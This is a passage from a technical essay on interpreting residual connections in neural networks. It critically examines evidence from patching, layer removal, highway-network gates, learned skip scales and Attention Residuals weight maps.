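Curth and colleagues also used patching, which copies part of one run into another. They changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", so that the model's answer changed. They then ran the changed story again but replaced the vector for one token at one layer with the vector from the original story. Let $D$ be the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one. The patch's recovery score is

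$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{changed}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{changed}}}$$

If $D$ is 4 for the original story, −2 for the changed one and 1 after the patch, the recovery is 3/6, or 0.5. Patching the changed word works well in early layers but stops working once other tokens also carry the changed relation.

In longer stories, patching the changed word usually stopped working at an earlier layer, so the models had begun to combine information across tokens sooner. Curth and colleagues take this as evidence that models use more layers to combine information when the chain is longer. But a longer story also has more tokens that can pick up the relation, so the difference may be partly due to length rather than difficulty. In stories about siblings, the information also tended to reach the last token earlier, but not in stories with a wider range of relations.

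These findings conflict less with those of Csordás and colleagues than they seem to. Csordás and colleagues found that late layers mainly serve the current token, and their depth score left that token out. Curth and colleagues looked at that token and found some dependence on difficulty. The studies also used different tasks and mostly different models, and there is limited evidence either way for pretrained models.

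Training on the task made the dependence clearer. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, either adjusting only the attention matrices through a small number of added weights or changing every weight. When only the attention matrices were adjusted, the logit lens showed answers at about the same layer for all story lengths. With full training, answers to harder stories appeared later, especially in larger models. Patching showed that both kinds of model used more layers to combine information in longer stories, but the fully trained ones used a much larger part of the network to do so.

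GPT-2 large originally had a perplexity of 15.6 on Wikipedia text, which rose to 15.7 after the limited training and to more than 1,000 after full training. The fully trained models also did worse on stories longer than those in training, whereas the others kept their accuracy. Curth and colleagues suggest that if a model must still handle ordinary language, its early layers can't be devoted to a new task. Csordás and colleagues had similarly reported that small transformers they trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps of a calculation, but that further training of an existing Llama model had only a marginal effect. How a model uses its depth therefore depends on its training as well as its architecture.

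After this training, the cosine was also markedly lower for longer stories than for shorter ones in almost all the models, which Curth and colleagues interpret as a sign of more new computation. The branch measures thus detected the strong effect in specialised models but not the weak one in ordinary models.

### Removing layers for good

A skipping experiment tests one layer at a time. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole blocks of layers from models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. They reasoned that if a block's output is nearly the same as its input, the layer after the block should work almost as well on the input. To choose a block of $n$ layers, they measured the angle between the stream $h_\ell$ entering the block and the stream leaving it:

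$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\!\left(\frac{h_\ell \cdot h_{\ell+n}}{\|h_\ell\|\,\|h_{\ell+n}\|}\right)$$

They removed the block with the smallest $d$ and usually "healed" the model with a little further training on web text.

A layer with a branch ratio $b$ below 1 can turn the stream by at most $\arcsin b$, so a ratio of 0.1 limits the angle to about 6 degrees and $d$ to about 0.03. A small angle doesn't imply a small ratio, because a branch that points along the stream can be large without turning it. The angle is arguably the better guide to which layers can be removed, since the next layer normalises its input, which removes most of the difference in length. In most models, the smallest angles were in the deeper layers, but blocks that included the final layer had some of the largest.

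On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge where guessing gives 25 percent, accuracy stayed nearly flat as layers were removed and then fell abruptly to chance. The fall came after removing 45 to 55 percent of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35 percent in Mistral 7B, 25 percent in Phi-2 and 20 percent in Qwen models. In healed models, the loss on ordinary text rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, with no jump where MMLU accuracy collapsed.

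The skipping experiments suggest why a test score can stay flat while the loss rises. A model gets a multiple-choice question right if it gives the correct letter the highest probability of the four, so small errors in the probabilities seldom change the score, but every error affects the loss.

Gromov and colleagues found that removing any number of layers from Llama 2 70B lowered its scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag. They suggest that deeper layers matter more for complicated computation, such as reasoning, than for storing knowledge. Another possible explanation is that errors add up when a model writes a long solution. If removing layers gave each of 100 tokens a 1 percent chance of ruining the solution, only about 37 percent of solutions would remain intact.

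To separate the two explanations, they had the pruned models reason in writing before answering MMLU questions. Accuracy again stayed flat at first, which counts against the explanation that errors accumulate. But the intact model scored only about 43 percent this way, versus about 69 percent when answering directly. The written reasoning wasn't helping, so the answers may not have depended on it much. HellaSwag doesn't fit the second explanation well either, since it is also a multiple-choice test.

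Healing, the retraining done after layers are removed, further limits what the results show about the original model. Without healing, removing the deepest layers except the last one did much more damage than removing the block with the smallest angle. With healing, the two methods performed about equally well. The angle is therefore a useful guide to which layers can be removed without retraining, but the choice matters much less after retraining. A healed model's good score shows that a shorter network can learn to do the task, but it doesn't show that the removed layers did nothing in the original model.

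Csordás and colleagues report that studies generally found models to be robust on most tasks when researchers skipped layers, swapped them or ran them in parallel, but that every study found mathematics to be an exception. They therefore ran their own experiments mainly on mathematics problems.

### From a small branch to an unimportant layer

A branch ratio can support some claims about a layer by itself, while others need a comparison or an intervention:

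| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The layer adds a short vector to its input | The branch ratio |
| The layer turns the stream only slightly | A small branch ratio, or the angle |
| Training made the layer's contribution small | The ratio in untrained copies of the network |
| The current prediction doesn't depend on the layer | Skipping or ablating it without retraining |
| Later tokens don't use the layer's output | Skipping it at earlier tokens only |
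| A shorter network could do the same work | Removing it, retraining, and testing several kinds of task |
| Harder problems use more layers | Problems that differ mainly in difficulty, with readouts or patching |

Researchers still infer the fourth claim from the first. Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, trained a small transformer to compute the values of variables defined by chains of equations. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so 20 + 5 gives 2. The model applies the same two layers repeatedly, solving more of the equations each time.

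Altabaa and colleagues explain how the model works in three main steps. At the position of the answer, attention in the first layer copies the names of the variables to be added. Attention in the second layer uses the names to fetch their values, and the second layer's MLP adds them up. To justify leaving the first layer's MLP out of this account, they measured its branch ratio over 256 samples. This is the size of the change the MLP makes to the residual stream, divided by the stream's length before the change. The ratio was relatively small, and they concluded that the MLP "does not change the residual stream significantly".

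The claim about length is correct, but it isn't enough reason to leave the MLP out of the explanation, because the second layer might read the one direction in which the MLP writes. The MLP may well be dispensable in this model. The other components seem able to do the task without it, and the model converts its state into discrete symbols after each pass, which would erase many small changes before the next one. But the second layer reads the stream before that conversion. A direct test of the claim would be to replace the MLP's output with its average and count how many equations the model still solves.

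## What can be read when a network learns how much to skip?

An ordinary residual layer adds its branch output to the skip path without scaling either, so researchers have to measure the two vectors to find out which is longer. In some designs, training sets the balance through a gate, a scale or a set of weights, which researchers can read from the trained network. These numbers can show which earlier results a layer uses and whether this changes with the input. But they are a poor guide to how much each source contributes, because a small number can multiply a long vector.

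### Gates in highway networks

Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Training Very Deep Networks*, described highway networks a few months before the first ResNets appeared. A highway layer computes

$$y = T(x) \odot H(x) + (1 - T(x)) \odot x, \qquad T(x) = \sigma(W_T\,x + b_T)$$

where $H(x)$ is what the layer computes and $T(x)$ is a list of gates, one between 0 and 1 for each coordinate. If a gate is at 0, the layer passes the coordinate on unchanged, and if it is at 1, the layer replaces it. In a ResNet, by contrast, the skip path stays fully open whatever the branch adds.

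The researchers studied two networks with 50 hidden layers, one trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and one on small photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100). They started the biases $b_T$ at −2 and −4, which on their own give gates of about 0.12 and 0.02, so every layer began by mostly copying its input.

Training made most of the biases even more negative. In the CIFAR-100 network, the early layers had the lowest biases, but their gates were also the most active on average. A gate with a bias of −4 is at 0.02 when $W_T x$ contributes nothing and at 0.88 when it contributes 6. A very negative bias can therefore make a gate selective without keeping it shut, so the bias alone doesn't show how much a layer does. Most gates in this network were active on average over the training images, but only a few opened for any single image. The average pattern of gate activity also differed between classes.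 The digits 0 and 7 differed mainly in the first 15 layers, while the differences between two CIFAR-100 classes were sparser and spread over the whole network.

Even the gate's value on a particular input doesn't show how much the layer does. Rearranging the formula gives

$$y - x = T(x) \odot (H(x) - x)$$

The change in a coordinate measures a layer's activity better than the gate does. If the coordinate is 0.50 and the layer computes 0.52, a gate of 0.9 changes the coordinate by only 0.018. If the coordinate is 1 and the layer computes −1, a gate of 0.1 changes it by 0.2. For one random training image, most coordinates stopped changing after about 15 layers in the MNIST network and about 40 in the CIFAR-100 network.

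Srivastava and colleagues then tested the layers one at a time by setting all of a layer's gates to zero, which forces it to copy its input. In the MNIST network, disabling an early layer raised the error significantly, while disabling any one of layers 15 to 45 had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-100 network, disabling any of the first 40 or so layers noticeably hurt performance. In both networks, the layers that mattered were roughly those where the coordinates were still changing.

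The paper concludes that about 60 percent of the MNIST network's layers don't learn to contribute to the result. This is slightly more than the experiment shows. It disabled only one layer at a time, so several layers might each make a small contribution that the others can replace. Performance was also measured on the training images, and a layer that helps with those might not help with new ones.

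### A learned scale on the skip path

A simpler design multiplies the skip path by a learned number that doesn't depend on the input. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Skip Connection with Layer Normalization in Transformers and ResNets*, tried this in a ResNet with 110 layers, trained on CIFAR-10. Each of its 54 blocks computed

$$y = \mathrm{LN}(w \odot x + F(x))$$

where $F(x)$ is the output of the computed branch, LN is layer normalisation, and $w$ is a learned vector whose entries all started at 1.

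After training, they sampled one such vector from the middle of the network. It had 32 entries and a length of 1.34, from which they calculated an average scale of 0.24. They took this as a sign that the model relies more on the computed branch, and suggested that this makes it more likely to overfit. The model reached a low training loss but a higher validation loss than their preferred design.

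The figure of 0.24 is the root mean square of the entries, $1.34/\sqrt{32}$. A vector with one entry of 1.34 and 31 zeros would give the same result. The figure also comes from only one vector, so scales elsewhere in the network could be quite different.

Even if every entry in every block were 0.24, the reading wouldn't follow, because other weights can compensate. Suppose the skip-path vector has length 10 and the branch output has length 2. Scaling the skip path by 0.24 shortens it to 2.4, so the branch seems to matter much more. But if training also shrinks the branch's last weights by the same factor, the branch output has length 0.48, and the ratio is still 0.2. The normalisation then removes the shared factor:

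$$\mathrm{LN}(0.24\,x + 0.24\,F(x)) = \mathrm{LN}(x + F(x))$$

Earlier weights can also compensate for a change in the skip path's scale. The vector $x$ comes from the previous block's layer normalisation, which multiplies each entry by a learned number. If those numbers grew fourfold, a scale of 0.25 would leave the skip path as strong as before. The branch output wouldn't change, because the branch begins by normalising $x$.

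Liu and colleagues also trained networks with fixed scales, which provide an indirect test of their reading. The error rates on CIFAR-10 were:

| Scale on the skip path | Without the final normalisation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 18.61% | 29.88% |
| Fixed at 1 | 6.31% | 7.72% |
| Fixed at 2 | 8.41% | 6.29% |
| Fixed at 3 | 9.23% | 6.07% |
| Learned, starting at 1 | | 8.66% |
| Learned, starting at 2 | | 6.45% |

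If a learned scale of 0.24 weakened the skip path as much as a fixed one would, we would expect an error rate of at least about 30 percent, but the actual rate was 8.66 percent. Other weights could have compensated for the small scale. A small scale may also mainly hurt performance when it is present early in training, and the learned scale was still close to 1 then. The sampled vector may also have been unusual.

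The table doesn't show that compensation happened. The network with a scale fixed at 0.5 could also have compensated by halving its branch outputs, but it still performed badly, so training doesn't always find this solution. To settle the question, one could run the trained network on images and compare the length of $F(x)$ with that of $w \odot x$. This branch ratio includes the scale, so it would reflect any compensation.

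### Attention over earlier layers

A gate or a scale sets the balance between one layer and everything before it. The Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, let each layer weight all the earlier outputs separately. The team works at Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, and treats every attention part and every MLP as a layer of its own. If $v_0$ is the token's starting vector and $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$, an ordinary transformer gives layer $l$ the plain sum $v_0 + v_1 + \dots + v_{l-1}$. Attention Residuals replaces it with

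$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{i \to l}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{i \to l} = \mathrm{softmax}_i\big(w_l \cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)$$

This is the attention formula applied across layers instead of tokens. The query $w_l$ is a learned vector shared by all tokens, but the weights still vary between tokens because the outputs $v_i$ do.

The queries start at zero, so training begins with equal weights. Equal weights average the earlier outputs, whereas an ordinary transformer sums them, but each layer normalises its input, which removes that difference. With $l$ sources, the neutral weight is therefore $1/l$, and a weight is only informative if it differs from that. With 20 sources, for example, a weight of 0.05 means only that the layer treats that source as an ordinary transformer would.

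Storing every output takes a lot of memory in a large model, so the team also built a block version, where each source is the sum of several consecutive layers' outputs. In their tests, the block version reached the same loss as an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much computation. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* that Kimi K3 now uses the design at the trillion-parameter scale.

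The Kimi Team published maps of the weights, averaged over tokens, for a model with 16 attention layers and 16 MLPs. Each layer gave the most weight to the output just before it. The starting vector kept some weight throughout the network, especially in the inputs to attention layers. MLPs drew mostly on recent outputs, while attention layers drew on a wider range. The model also learned a few shortcuts, such as a large weight in layer 4 on some of the earliest outputs. The block version had the same overall pattern with sharper weights. The team suggests that attention moves information between distant layers and MLPs work locally.

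These maps might suggest that the older outputs hardly matter. The team's comparisons of separately trained models point the other way:

| How the model combines earlier outputs | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.766 |
| Weights on the last eight outputs and the starting vector only | 1.764 |
| Learned weights that are the same for every token | 1.749 |
| Full Attention Residuals | 1.737 |

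Limiting the weights to the eight most recent outputs and the starting vector removed nearly all of the improvement over the plain sum. So although the largest weights go to nearby outputs, the smaller weights on distant ones seem to matter a lot in total.

In the third row, weights that do not depend on the token still provided about 60 percent of the improvement, so the averaged maps probably capture a good part of what the weights do. They leave out the part that varies with the token, as the average gates in highway networks did.

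### Weights in two later variants

Qin and colleagues extend the design by making four versions, or streams, of every source. One is the original vector, and the other three also mix in vectors from up to 3, 7 or 11 preceding tokens. Each stream has its own query and weights over the sources, and gates then combine the four results.

They mapped the weights in a model with 10 billion parameters, 15 transformer layers and eight blocks. As in the Kimi Team's model, attention layers spread their weight widely, with a substantial share on the starting vector and the early blocks. MLPs concentrated theirs on fewer sources, usually the current or the latest block, or one particular block that many layers used. In MLPs after the first block, the second and third streams gave the starting vector a lot of weight, while the first and fourth gave it little. The second and fourth streams often gave more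 weight to block 6, and the third to block 7.

Two groups found broad weights before attention and concentrated ones before MLPs, which makes this the best-supported pattern so far. However, the second study's weights leave out the gates that combine the streams, and a nearly closed gate makes a stream's weights irrelevant, as in gated attention. Replacing the learned gates with a plain average and retraining raised the loss only from 1.847 to 1.851, so the model doesn't seem to need finely tuned gates.

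Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) report a different pattern in *Delta Attention Residuals*. They claim that the weights in Attention Residuals become nearly uniform in deep layers, where the largest weight falls to about 0.2. In their own design, the largest weight stays at about 0.6. The deep layers of that design put more than half of their weight on particular early outputs, and an unusually large share goes to the starting vector.

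The claim about the original design is doubtful. The models behind these figures had 28 layers and 28 blocks, so uniform weights at the top of the network would be about 0.04, and 0.2 is five times that. The researchers also used their own reimplementation. They attribute the flat weights to the sources being running sums of all earlier outputs, which resemble each other. But the Kimi Team's formula uses separate outputs, and *Depth Memory* (2026) and *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describe it that way too. The paper is also inconsistent, since its appendix describes sums that restart at every block.

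Their reimplementation also predicted text worse than an ordinary transformer in the larger models, whereas the Kimi Team and Qin and colleagues both found that the original design predicted better than one at every size they tested. The reimplementation's largest model was trained on about 1.3 billion tokens, compared with 39 to 119 billion for the Kimi Team's small models. Either the shorter training or the reimplementation itself could explain the difference.

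The two largest weights, 0.2 and 0.6, also mean different things. The delta design keeps the plain sum and adds the weighted outputs to it:

$$\hat h_l = \sum_i v_i + \sum_i \alpha_{i \to l}\, v_i = \sum_i (1 + \alpha_{i \to l})\, v_i$$

A source with a weight of 0.6 is therefore multiplied by 1.6. If there are 28 sources, the others have an average weight of about 0.015 and are multiplied by about 1.015, so the source with the largest weight counts about 1.6 times as much as a typical one. In the original design, a largest weight of 0.2 leaves about 0.03 for each of the others, so the source with the largest weight counts nearly seven times as much. By this measure, the supposedly uniform weights are more selective, although overlap between running sums would reduce the contrast.

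A large weight may mean that a layer takes nothing extra from earlier outputs. When Luo and colleagues converted an existing model to their design, they added an empty source that starts as a vector of zeros, so that a layer could leave the plain sum unchanged. The largest weight in the converted model averaged 0.87, but one can't tell from that number alone whether the weight went to a useful output or to the empty source.

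### From a weight to a contribution

Ordinary attention weights leave out the length of the vectors they multiply, and so do weights over layers. The formula for Attention Residuals normalises the layers' outputs when it calculates the weights, so that layers with long outputs don't automatically get large weights. But it applies the weights to the original outputs, so a layer's contribution depends on both its weight and the length of its output. These lengths do seem to differ between layers, since the loss rose from 1.737 to 1.743 when the Kimi Team removed the normalisation.

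*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model that uses the block version. This model keeps a learned scale inside the normalisation because it improved performance. The normalised vectors can then differ in length, but only because of their directions, so a layer still can't get a larger weight just by producing a longer output.

Direction matters too, because the weighted vectors can cancel. To take both into account, we can calculate the share of the input $h_l$ that each source supplies along $h_l$'s own direction:

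$$s_i = \frac{\alpha_{i \to l}\; v_i \cdot h_l}{\|h_l\|^2}$$

These shares add up to 1, but they can be negative. Suppose a layer has three sources:

| Source | Weight | Length after weighting | Share of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 8% |
| (0, 10) | 0.3 | 3 | 138% |
| (0, −10) | 0.1 | 1 | −46% |

The layer's input is (0.6, 2). The source with the largest weight supplies only 8 percent of it, and the third source cancels part of what the second adds.

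A layer could also put most of its weight on a very short vector, much as attention heads do with the first token, without changing the balance among the other sources. If the starting vector is much shorter than the layer outputs, this could explain some of the weight it receives in these models. The maps show only the weights, so they can't rule this out.

The weights also measure only direct use. Layer 10 may give layer 2's output a weight near zero but still depend on it, because layer 9 used it and layer 10 uses layer 9. The large weights on the most recent output make such indirect routes especially likely. Tracing them would require multiplying the weights along each route, as attention rollout does. This would produce similar errors, because it ignores what each layer does to its input.

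### Changing the weights in a trained model

Srivastava and colleagues directly tested whether trained highway networks need particular layers by closing all of a layer's gates at once. This doesn't show whether a gate at 0.8 matters more than one at 0.2.

The evidence for the newer designs is weaker. The Kimi Team, Luo and colleagues, and Qin and colleagues report ablations that compare models trained separately with different designs. These ablations don't change any weights in a finished model, so, like the scores of healed models, they don't show what the original model used.

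The missing experiment is fairly simple for Attention Residuals. Researchers could set one source's weight to zero in one layer, scale up the others so they sum to 1 again, and measure the change in the model's predictions. Repeating this for many sources and layers would show whether the weight predicts the effect, and whether the share $s_i$ predicts it better. They could also give every token the average weights from the published maps. If predictions stayed nearly the same, the maps would be a good summary of how the model combines its layers.
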